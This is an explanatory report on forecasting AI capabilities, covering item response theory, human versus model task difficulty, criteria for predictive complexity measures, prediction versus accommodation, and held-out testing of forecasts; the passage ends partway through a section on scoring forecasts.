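# Predictive and Post-Hoc Complexity Measures in Forecasting AI Capabilities

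## Background: tasks, difficulty and success rates

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating in advance which tasks an AI system will be able to do, and how reliably. Forecasters usually base these estimates on a complexity measure, which is a number meant to track how hard a task is or how capable a model is. Examples are the time a skilled person needs to finish the task and the amount of computation used to train the model.

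People may want to know whether today's systems can do a task that none has tried, or whether a future model will be able to do a task that present models cannot. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) work on the first question, where the difficult cases are a newly released agent with no test results and a draft set of tasks that no agent has attempted. One reason they give for predicting results instead of running the test is that an evaluation of one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks, costs $350 to $500 on average.

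### Models, agents and success rates

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input into an output, such as a prediction or a piece of text. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of AI systems, which also include other parts, such as a user interface. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, for instance by creating files or acting on the web. To work as an agent, a language model needs a scaffold, which consists of the tools, prompts and control code through which it acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the usual tools.

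An agent is a model plus a scaffold, so pairing one model with different scaffolds gives different agents. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) collects results for 497 agents built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench Verified, each task is a real problem report from a Python project, and an agent succeeds if its repair passes the project's tests. Language models' output is usually somewhat random, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Its success rate on the task is the probability that a run succeeds, which evaluators estimate as the fraction of several runs that succeed. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, took 50 runs per problem for their small models but only five for a larger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-20B.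 With five runs, the estimate can only be a multiple of 20%.

Evaluators also choose what counts as success. If a system has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in five attempts about 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The task therefore looks hard if the system gets only one attempt, and fairly easy if one success in five attempts is enough.

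The score that developers publish for a benchmark is usually an average over its tasks. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes two interpretations of this average. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions. Generalized accuracy, which forecasters nearly always want, is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Its error bars are wider because the benchmark is only a sample of that population.

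### Before, during and after an attempt

Krsteski and Meyer sort signals of difficulty by when an observer can record them. Before a system attempts a task, the signals can come only from the task itself, and the length of its description is a crude one. During execution, some training programs track how often the learner currently succeeds and choose the next exercises to be neither too easy nor too hard. Afterwards, an observer can calculate the share of agents that solved the task.

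Krsteski and Meyer group human completion time with the signals recorded after a task is done, since somebody has to do the task before anyone can time it. That makes sense for their purpose, which is to save the cost of running things. A forecast about an AI system should instead classify measures by whether they were available before that system ran on the task, because a person can do the task years before the system exists. A measure that was available by then is an advance measure, while a post-hoc measure is derived from the same results it is used to explain.

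By this standard, even old test results can be advance information. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of every question in six datasets from the results of thousands of models on a public leaderboard. They then ran models of the Qwen3 family, which had played no part in the estimates. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. The difficulties were post-hoc for the leaderboard models and advance for Qwen3. (An advance measure can still forecast badly; whether it beats a cheap guess is a separate test.)

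### The Rasch model

Most of this literature estimates task difficulties from a table of results using item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. In an invented example, three systems each try four programming tasks once, and a table records each success as 1 and each failure as 0.

| System | Rename a variable | Fix a failing test | Add a feature | Double a library's speed |
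|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved by | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The table's columns show that the tasks get harder from left to right, and its rows show that A is the strongest system. As long as the table is full, counting successes is enough to rank the tasks by difficulty and the systems by strength.

Real tables have missing results. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026), for example, had results for 51 percent of its model and task pairs. If A and B had never tried to fix the failing test, that task would have a solve rate of zero (0 of 1), the same as the library task, only because the weakest system was the one that tried it. IRT avoids this problem by estimating system abilities and task difficulties together, so a failure by a weak system is only weak evidence that a task is hard.

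The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P(success) is the probability that a given system solves a given task. Ability is a single number for each system across all tasks, and difficulty is a single number for each task across all systems. Papers often write ability as θ and difficulty as β, but *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses β for easiness, so a larger β means an easier question. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, and the whole expression converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a number between 0 and 1. When the two are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half, so a task's difficulty is the ability at which a system succeeds half the time.

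If system B has ability 1 and adding the feature has difficulty 2, the gap is −1 and B's probability of success is 1 / (1 + 2.718), or about 0.27. B's failure in the table was therefore the likelier result, though a success would not have been very surprising. For the failing test, with an assumed difficulty of 0, the gap is +1 and B's probability is 0.73. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

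The probability of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability. The zero point is therefore arbitrary and has to be fixed, which Krsteski and Meyer do by centring the abilities at zero. A difficulty of 2 has meaning only on the scale used to estimate it.

The values above are assumptions because they can't be estimated from the table. Nobody doubled the library's speed, so the column would look much the same whether the task's difficulty was 4 or 40. Liu and colleagues had this problem with Cybench, a benchmark of computer security challenges, and dropped every task that no model had solved, since the fitted difficulties would have been unreliable. This is a nuisance for forecasters, because people often ask about tasks that no AI system can do yet.

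Researchers have extended the formula in two ways. Liu and colleagues use the two-parameter version, which multiplies the gap by a discrimination value specific to each task. On a task with high discrimination, success goes from unlikely to likely over a narrow range of ability. Ge and colleagues instead treat an agent's ability as the sum of one part for the model and one for the scaffold. They can then estimate the probability of success for a model and scaffold that nobody has run together, provided that each appears somewhere in the data.

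Neither change addresses the bigger assumption, that a single number can describe a model's ability. Language models differ systematically in which questions favour them, so *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* adds a term to the Rasch formula to account for this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a similar formula to whole benchmarks and examined where its predictions were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that different laboratories optimize for different things.

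Fitted difficulty also does not distinguish hard tasks from broken ones. One task in Krsteski and Meyer's data, a repair to the web framework Django, has a success rate of 9 percent and a difficulty of 2.58, which puts it in the hardest tenth of SWE-bench Verified. An OpenAI audit had flagged the task's description for omitting information the solver needs. The formula has no separate term for such flaws, so any effect they have on the success rate is counted as difficulty.

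### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

A Rasch fit estimates how difficult each task is for the systems in the table. Difficulty for people is a different quantity, so a forecaster who has only human ratings needs to know how closely the two agree.

Human and model difficulty agree best across broad kinds of task. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares children with models that handle both images and text, on six cognitive tasks. The tasks that were hard for the children tended to be hard for the models too, although the models were very good at vocabulary and very bad at mental rotation. Within a single task, the agreement between items was mostly positive but weak. For example, the children did relatively better on addition and the models on fractions. Human difficulty ratings are therefore more useful for predicting which kinds of task models will find hard than for predicting which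 of two similar items will be harder.

Difficulty labels on individual questions are poor predictors of how hard the questions are for models. NIST looked at 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found only a weak relationship between difficulty for the models and the level the question writers had assigned. Kordi and colleagues compared their fitted difficulties with school grade, question length and similar stand-ins for human difficulty. The highest rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition maths problems. The correlation for the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on one maths dataset and −0.08 on another.

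These figures probably overstate how much people and models differ in what they find hard. A grade level is a guess at what people find hard, and NIST acknowledges that the writers' labels may be wrong about humans too.

Studies with measured human results find more overlap in some cases, but they don't entirely agree. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition maths problems whose difficulty was measured from secondary school students' results. They trained a probe, a simple predictor that takes a model's internal activations as input, to estimate how hard each problem would be for GPT-OSS-20B. The correlation between the probe's ranking and the students' fell from about 0.65 when the model reasoned briefly to about 0.45 when it reasoned at length. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and models on deliberately obscured program code. Only the models trained to reason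 had a pattern of successes that resembled the human one, with correlations of roughly 0.24 to 0.30.

The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. The maths study varied the reasoning effort of one model, while the code study compared different models. The probe also became less accurate at the longer reasoning setting, so some of the drop could be measurement noise.

Two easy substitutes for human results look unpromising. One is to ask language models how hard people will find a question. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), the models' estimates agreed with one another more than with the difficulties measured in humans. The other is to use surface features of the text, such as sentence length and word rarity. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) tested such features on a dataset of sentence pairs with three small, older language models.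 All the text features together explained less than 10 percent of the variation in how hard the items were for the models to learn. Disagreement among human annotators about the right answer did track this difficulty, but measuring it requires people to do the task.

### The two steps of a forecast

Any capability forecast must place the task on a scale and then estimate where a present or future system will stand on that scale. The first step uses measures of the task, such as human completion time, features of the text or a fitted difficulty. The second uses measures of the model, such as its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), its training compute or a fitted ability. Estimating a success probability requires information about both the task and the system that will attempt it.

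To estimate a familiar agent's success rate on a new task, Ge and colleagues predict the task's difficulty from material such as the problem report and the tests, subtract it from the agent's known ability, and apply the Rasch formula to the difference. If a new model already exists, its unknown ability can be estimated from its answers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does this by running the model on questions whose difficulties are known and finding the ability that best fits the results.

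The ability of a model that hasn't been built can't be measured, so it has to be estimated from a trend. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes forecasting a general capability score first and then converting it into benchmark performance, partly because more data may exist for each of these steps than for forecasting benchmark performance directly. Ho and colleagues show the whole procedure. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. GPT-5, then at the frontier, scored about 2.65. The best models' scores had risen by about 0.55 units a year, and extending that trend gave a score of around 4.4 by October 2028.

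An error in either step alone makes the forecast wrong. If a task's true difficulty equals the system's ability, the correct forecast is a 50 percent chance of success. A forecaster who overestimates the difficulty by two units will predict 12 percent, and one who overestimates the ability by two units will predict 88 percent. If a forecaster overestimates both by the same amount, the errors cancel and the forecast is correct by coincidence, which could mislead anyone who checks only that forecast.

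On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, such errors shift the forecast dates. At 0.55 units a year, frontier models would need three years to reach a score of 50 percent on a benchmark that is now 1.65 units above them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the pace is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, so the wait could be anywhere from about two and a half years to three years and eight months. This range reflects only the uncertainty of the second step. Ho and colleagues also suspect that they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet scored well. At their central pace, each unit of overestimate makes the forecast date about 1.8 years too late.

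## What makes a complexity measure predictive

If "complex" only means that models fail a task, then calling a task complex after every model has failed it restates those failures and cannot forecast them. For example, Revelo, which offers a set of 20 freelance programming tasks, labels a task "Challenging" if its pass rate is 0 percent, which is accurate but cannot explain why the pass rate was 0.

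A label like this can still forecast other results. For example, the difficulties that Kordi and colleagues fitted to old models helped forecast results for the Qwen3 family. Whether a measure is post-hoc therefore depends on the question it is used to answer. In the earlier example of three systems and four programming tasks, the fitted difficulty of adding a feature cannot explain system B's failure, but it can help forecast whether a new system D will manage the same task. A fifth task that no system has tried would have no fitted difficulty.

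### Seven criteria

A complexity measure is predictive only if a forecaster can compute it before the result exists. The amount of help a person gave an AI agent during a task doesn't meet this requirement, at least for that agent, because nobody can count the hints until the run is over.

The definition should also be independent of AI systems' results. A fitted difficulty is not, even when it is available in time. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that fitted values depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks went into the fit. This would matter little if the Rasch formula held exactly, but in practice coding tasks will look easy if the fit includes many systems that specialize in coding. They propose 18 written rubrics instead, which describe levels of demand from 0 to 5 and above. A logic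 puzzle might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds, whichever systems attempt it later.

Forecasters should settle the definition and the fitted curve before they see the results. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written after a forecast turned out too cautious, reports a colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs may track "intrinsic difficulty" better than the time one person needs. This is plausible because agents are cheap and patient enough to do the documentation and coordination that let a team split up a project. But results the colleague already knew can't test the suggestion. The curve leaves as much room for adjustment as the definition does. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gives an example from the AI Futures group's model of AI timelines. One parameter, which sets how sharply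 growth accelerates, can move the arrival of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, so a forecaster who could pick its value afterwards would rarely be wrong.

To be useful, a measure that meets these three conditions must also predict better than a simple baseline. Video length fails this test in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions about videos, each annotated with the length of footage needed to answer it. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. The model's average score was 48.7 percent, and predicting that score for every question would have been almost as accurate as using the lengths.

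A predictive measure must also keep its advantage over the baseline on new tasks, new systems and later dates. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the time people needed appeared to predict GPT-4 Turbo's results well but those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly. METR found that the relationship weakened as models approached the top of the benchmark. A measure can therefore work on the systems it was first tested on and fail on later ones. Evaluators can test each condition separately by holding back tasks, systems or recent results.

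A predictive measure must also be calibrated, because a measure can rank tasks perfectly and still give the wrong probabilities. METR's method for estimating a time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time) can go wrong in this way when a benchmark publishes only an overall score. The method then assumes that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Suppose the true multiplier is 1.28 and the estimated horizon is correct. The method would predict 92 percent success on a task one sixteenth as long as the horizon, while the true rate would be 73 percent. Both multipliers put the tasks in the same order, so a rank correlation would not reveal the error.

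Finally, a forecast must be specific enough for some result to refute it. Karl Popper made this the mark of a scientific theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) summarises his objection to theories flexible enough to explain any outcome. A forecast that AI will reach a three-year time horizon by a given date currently fails this criterion. METR asks whether an AI with that horizon could replace a person who still gets feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone, and concludes that there is no right answer because its test suite has no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person. Until someone chooses an interpretation, the forecast could be judged right or wrong on the same evidence.

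### Sufficiency

A measure could meet all seven criteria and still leave out much of what makes tasks hard. The second part of a two-part series on evaluating AI systems, which began with *Benchmarking Real Work* in 2026, proposes four properties for any task attribute used in forecasting. People should be able to measure the attribute before AI systems can do the task. It should be interpretable, so that people can guess its value for tasks they lack detailed data on. The trend in AI capabilities, expressed in that attribute, should be stable over time. The attribute should also be sufficient, or nearly so, to explain task difficulty.

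An attribute is sufficient if, once a forecaster knows its value, no other feature of the task improves the prediction. For any given system, this means:

P(success | attribute, other task features) = P(success | attribute)

The vertical bar means "given". The series expresses the idea with a different equation, in which the attribute is human completion time:

true difficulty = f(human completion time) + error

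One could write this equation for any attribute, even the number of letters in the task's title, by choosing some function f and calling the remainder the error. It implies sufficiency only if the error is unrelated to all other features of the task.

Suppose an agent attempts a set of tasks that would each take a human two hours. Half are clean, with a clear goal and automatic tests, and half are fuzzy, meaning that it is hard to judge whether the work is good. The agent solves 70 percent of the clean tasks and 30 percent of the fuzzy ones. A forecaster who knows only that a task takes two hours would correctly predict an average success rate of 50 percent, but knowing whether each task is fuzzy would improve every prediction, so completion time alone is not sufficient here. A benchmark's makers can also introduce bias unintentionally. If nine in ten of their two-hour tasks are clean, the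 agent will score 66 percent on them, but it will solve only 50 percent of its users' two-hour tasks if half of those are fuzzy.

*Benchmarking Real Work* raises this worry about HCAST, a suite of software tasks that METR uses. It proposes collecting fuzzy tasks from engineers' daily work instead. An engineer saves the state of the code and a rough specification before starting a job, and an AI tool later turns them into a task with grading conditions. Checking the grades takes fairly little effort because the engineer has just done the work. Whether human time is close to sufficient is an empirical question, and METR's tasks provide the most direct evidence on it.

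For the error to be "unrelated" to other features, those features must not change its average or its spread. In the Rasch formula, a system whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73 percent of the time. If the difficulty of fuzzy tasks is equally likely to be two units higher or two units lower than expected, the average difficulty stays the same but the success rate drops to 61 percent. Knowing whether a task is fuzzy therefore still improves the forecast.

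The series also describes near-sufficiency as explaining most of what makes a task hard, which is a somewhat different property. An attribute that explains 80 percent of the variation in difficulty would be very useful, but it would not be sufficient if fuzziness explained the rest. Another attribute might explain only 30 percent and still be sufficient, because nothing else observable about the tasks helps predict difficulty. The 80 percent attribute is better for forecasting, provided that the mix of clean and fuzzy tasks doesn't change.

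### The price of freelance work

The job prices in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark looked, on paper, like an excellent attribute for forecasting. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes the benchmark as more than 1,400 real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, with payouts totalling $1 million. Each job came with the price a client had paid. These prices were independent of any AI system's results and easy to interpret, and METR expected them to be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer would need.

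METR reports that the performance of OpenAI's model o1 on freelance tasks had no significant correlation with their price range. This surprised METR because the skills involved seem close to those in HCAST and SWE-bench Verified, and it still offered no explanation in its January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons. There are two possible explanations, though neither has direct support. Clients may pay for things that have little to do with difficulty, such as urgency or how much the fault is costing them. Or the part of a cheap job that is hard for the model may be easy for a freelancer.

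The second part of the 2026 series cites price in SWE-Lancer as an example of an attribute that was not sufficient, which understates its weakness. An insufficient attribute can still be a good predictor, as completion time was for clean and fuzzy tasks, but price seems to have been of little or no use for predicting o1's performance. (A result that is not statistically significant does leave room for a weak relationship, and o1 is only one model.) METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" from such data and suggests tracking the share of the money that a model earns, or simply its average success rate. In the first of these, price serves as a weight for economic value, so it doesn't need to track difficulty.

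### Portfolios of attributes

If no single attribute is sufficient, forecasters could track several. The 2026 series suggests starting with the labour cost of carrying out the solution, the wall-clock time for a similar task, the value of a solution to a buyer, and the amount of information a person had to supply when doing the task with an AI. Researchers would then check which attributes predict difficulty and examine the tasks with the largest prediction errors. Anything those tasks have in common is a candidate for the next attribute.

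A portfolio is harder to interpret than a single number. People have a rough idea of how long real jobs take, so they can notice when a benchmark contains too few long tasks, but they have no similar intuition for a list of eight attributes. According to the series, forecasts fitted to many attributes are also likely to be less robust.

The paper recommends using the combined human and AI cost of a task as the headline number. This is the hourly rate of the people involved multiplied by their time, plus the money spent on running AI models. The main advantage is that cost can be measured while people work as they normally would. Human completion times are getting hard to collect because few people will do a long software task without AI assistance. The cost figure also covers teams and handoffs, and it values an expert's hour above a beginner's.

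This combined cost depends on the AI systems available at the time. Suppose an engineer who charges $100 an hour works for three hours and spends $40 on an agent, for a total of $340. A year later, the same task might take one hour and $60 of agent time, for a total of $160. By this measure, the task would have become less than half as hard, even though it hadn't changed. The series proposes keeping separate sets of tasks for different periods, such as the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. That would make the dates explicit, but combined cost would still fail the criterion of independence from AI results, because it is partly a post-hoc measure for the agents that helped with the work.

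### Prediction and accommodation

Adding attributes to a measure also makes it easier to match results that researchers already have. In this invented example, two measures account equally well for an agent's results on six programming tasks.

| Task | Human time | Files to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 1 | solved |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 2 | solved |
| 3 | 40 minutes | 3 | solved |
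| 4 | 2 hours | 5 | failed |
| 5 | 4 hours | 8 | failed |
| 6 | 9 hours | 12 | failed |
| 7 | 6 hours | 1 | not yet run |

The rule "the agent solves tasks that take a person under an hour" fits all six results, and so does "the agent solves tasks that change fewer than four files". Task 7 is an obscure bug that a person needs six hours to find but can fix by changing one line, so the time rule predicts failure and the file rule predicts success. More tasks like the first six would not distinguish the rules, because the long tasks in that group also change many files. Researchers need several tasks on which the rules give different predictions, since an agent can solve one by luck.

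Six results are also easy to match by chance. A feature that is unrelated to difficulty and has a different value for each task has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all three solved tasks below all three failed ones. A researcher who searches through 40 such features will find, on average, two that fit perfectly. If the researcher had named one such feature before running the tasks, it would have had only a 1 in 20 chance of fitting as well.

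Philosophers of science call this the difference between prediction and accommodation. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about the irregularity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but he is usually credited with predicting it because he seems not to have used it in building general relativity.

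Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, base the case for prediction on the danger of fitting noise. Applied to complexity measures, the argument runs as follows:

1. Test results contain noise, for instance because an agent gets lucky on a run.
2. A measure with enough adjustable parts can fit the noise as well as the real pattern.
3. The noise will be different next time, so fitting it makes forecasts worse.
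4. Researchers who had all the results when they built a measure may have fitted the noise in them. Researchers who had only some of the results can't have fitted the noise in the rest, and success on the rest is a sign that they did not overfit the part they had.

Other things being equal, a measure that predicted results deserves more trust than one that accommodated them. The qualification is important. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, who end up with the same data. If both propose the same theory, Penny's successful prediction gives no reason to trust her copy more than Annie's. Her prediction matters when outsiders do not know what the theories are or how the scientists built them.

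When outsiders do know, they can check for overfitting with a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. A two-parameter measure with a log probability of −10 scores −12. A six-parameter measure with a log probability of −8 fits better but scores −14, so the simpler measure should predict better. The score can't distinguish the time rule from the file rule, because each has one adjustable threshold and fits perfectly. It also doesn't correct for a search through 40 features unless the analyst includes the search in the calculation.

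Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, reaches a related conclusion from statistics. She splits the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Bias comes from using the wrong form of model, and estimation variance comes from fitting it to a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain a phenomenon tries to minimise bias, while a forecaster tries to minimise the total error, which is the sum of squared bias, estimation variance and noise. Suppose the noise is 4 and the true account of difficulty involves eight attributes. Fitting all eight to a small dataset might give no bias but an estimation variance of 5, for a total of 9. Fitting a single attribute might give a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 1, for a total of 7. The single-attribute model would then predict better even though it is false, which is a good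 reason to be careful with portfolios when data are scarce.

Shmueli also warns that researchers often mistake explanatory power for predictive power. She and a colleague searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims. Only seven of those included proper predictive modelling or testing.

Some philosophers deny that prediction has any special value. John Maynard Keynes thought its virtue "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds are what support it. Colin Howson gave the example of an urn with black and white tickets. After many draws, the share of black tickets drawn is a very well supported estimate of the share in the urn, although it comes entirely from the data it fits. Similarly, if an agent solves a task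 in 600 of 1,000 independent runs, the 60 percent success rate is an accommodation of those results but also an excellent forecast for the next run.

A simple theory fitted to existing data can be as well supported as one that predicted the data. In Howson's urn example, the estimate has one adjustable number and could be based on thousands of draws, and nobody doubts the form of the model. Hitchcock and Sober can accept this example, since they suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Complexity measures rarely start with this much support, because the form of the model is in dispute.

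According to Dellsén, accommodation has an advantage over prediction, because data collected before a hypothesis was formed cannot have been manipulated to suit it. Forecasters who grade their own predictions have a motive to be lenient in borderline cases, which they would not have had if they had recorded the results before forming a view.

### Uses of post-hoc measures

A measure that forecasts nothing may still help diagnose a failure. Zhou and colleagues describe a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, which faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Only the second ability is too low for the task, so its developers should look there. Counting failures by cause can also help. OSWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, and its creators traced 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. That suggests poor tools may be holding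 the agents back more than poor reasoning. METR doubts that this is the whole explanation, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can work from a web page's underlying code instead of an image.

Post-hoc difficulties can also expose flawed tasks. If strong systems fail a question as often as weak ones do, the answer key may be wrong. METR proposes an item response theory (IRT) analysis of GPQA-Diamond to find out whether faulty labels explain why o3-mini's success depended so little on how long people needed to answer. Such flaws matter most to forecasters who need high reliability. If 2 percent of a benchmark's tasks are broken, even a perfect system will score 98 percent, and METR's method would give every model a time horizon of zero at 99 percent reliability.

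Researchers can also draw hypotheses from unexpected failures. A researcher who notices that an agent fails more often on fuzzy tasks can write a rubric for fuzziness, use it to rate a new set of tasks, and publish predicted success rates before running the agent on them.

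## How held-out tests work and how they mislead

The cleanest way to test a complexity measure is to publish predictions and wait for the results, but this is slow, and running agents is expensive. Most researchers instead use existing results and hide some of them until the predictor has made its forecasts. This held-out test works only if the hidden results did not influence how the predictor was built or chosen.

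### The steps of a test

Ge and colleagues ran a typical held-out test on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair tasks:

1. They fixed the measure, a formula that converts features of a task into a difficulty.
2. They split the tasks at random into five parts and set one part aside, with every agent's results on it.
3. On the other four parts, they fitted the Rasch model to get abilities and difficulties, and then chose the formula's weights so that it came close to those difficulties.
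4. They applied the formula to the hidden tasks. Each predicted difficulty, combined with an agent's ability, gave a success probability.
5. They scored these probabilities with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. After each part had taken its turn as the hidden one, the average was 0.841, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
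6. They scored a baseline in the same way. It assumed that an agent would solve every hidden task at its average rate on the other tasks, and it reached 0.718.
7. They fitted a Rasch model to all the results, including the hidden ones, as an upper bound. It reached 0.945.

A score of 0.841 is hard to judge without the other two scores, 0.718 and 0.945. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) combines such scores by measuring how much of the gap between a naive baseline and the best achievable score a theory closes. In its example of how people value lotteries, expected utility theory closes 11 percent of the gap and a later rival, cumulative prospect theory, closes 95 percent. The formula used by Ge and colleagues closes (0.841 − 0.718) / (0.945 − 0.718), or 54 percent.

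That figure somewhat understates how well the formula predicts. The upper bound comes from a model fitted to the same results it is scored on, including agents' lucky and unlucky runs, so no real forecast could reach it. The lottery study has a fairer upper bound, because it takes people's average answer to each lottery in one dataset and tests those averages on another.

### What to hold out

Researchers can hide more than tasks. This table lists the options in a rough order of difficulty for the forecaster.

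| Hidden from the predictor | What it has already seen | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single results | Every task and every system, in other pairings | Filling gaps in a table of results |
| Tasks | The same systems on other tasks from the benchmark | Forecasts for known systems on new tasks of a familiar kind |
| Whole benchmarks | The same systems on other benchmarks | Forecasts for known systems on tasks of an unfamiliar kind |
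| Systems | The same tasks, attempted by other systems | Forecasts for new systems that resemble the old ones |
| Everything after a date | Only what existed on that date | Forecasts about as far ahead as the test period, if trends hold |

Predicting how a known system will do on new tasks doesn't yet show how a future system will do. In the test on SWE-bench Verified, each agent's ability was estimated from its results on the other tasks, and no such results exist for a model that hasn't been built.

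Cross-validation splits the data into parts and hides each in turn. It makes good use of scarce data, and the result depends less on one lucky split. But when the split is random, the hidden tasks closely resemble the visible ones. Many tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the same few software projects, so a formula could do well by learning which kinds of repair are hard in those projects.

Leave-one-benchmark-out testing prevents a measure from learning from other tasks in the benchmark it is tested on. Researchers hide a whole benchmark, fit the measure on the others, test it on the hidden one, and repeat this for each benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer compared this method with hiding random tasks, using 17 agent benchmarks. The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.399 with randomly hidden tasks and 0.225 with hidden benchmarks. The choice of split can also change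 which statistical method looks best. Of the four they compared, random forests ranked first on hidden tasks and last on hidden benchmarks.

Raw scores from different splits are not always comparable. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, one version of the formula tested by Ge and colleagues scored an AUC of 0.743 when they fitted it to other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.696 when they fitted it only to three other benchmarks. The formula's lead over the baseline still grew, because the baseline fell further, from 0.656 to 0.571. An agent's success rate elsewhere is a poor guide to its success rate on SWE-bench Pro, which made the baseline easier to beat. The larger lead therefore doesn't show that the formula works better on unfamiliar benchmarks.

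Hiding systems is a demanding test only if the hidden systems are really new. Ge and colleagues' hidden agents were new pairings of models and scaffolds, though every model and scaffold appeared elsewhere in the data. The AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.930, close to the upper bound of 0.949. This is good evidence about new pairings, but it provides no evidence about new models.

Forecasters mostly care about systems stronger than any in the data, and research on benchmark prediction suggests that methods break down on such systems. Benchmark prediction means estimating a model's overall score from its answers to a small share of the questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. All of them relied on the new model resembling those used for fitting, and they got markedly worse when the new model was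 stronger.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a similar test. The researchers fitted methods to models from the bottom 50 or 70 percent of the ranking, then tested the methods on models from the top 30 percent. Taking the average score on a random sample of questions beat every method but one. The exception, which corrects a regression's predictions using its errors on the sampled questions, beat the average only by an amount within the margin of error. If the researchers had chosen the test models at random from the whole ranking, the more elaborate methods would have looked much better.

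An expanding-window backtest hides data after a cutoff date from the forecasting method, then tests the method's predictions against it. Researchers sort the models by release date and divide them into, say, four groups. They fit the method to the oldest group and predict the next, then fit it to the two oldest groups and predict the third, and so on. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this with 38 models in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Some of their test periods lasted only two months, which they acknowledge is little evidence about longer-term forecasts. Backtests are also vulnerable to hindsight, because the people choosing the methods know what happened after the cutoff date.

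### Five ways to score a forecast

| Score | Question it answers | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Do successes get higher predicted probabilities than failures? | 1 |
| Rank correlation | Is the predicted order of difficulty right? | 1 |
| Calibration error | Do tasks with a forecast of 70 percent succeed 70 percent of the time? | 0 |
| Brier score | How far are the probabilities from what happened? | 0 |
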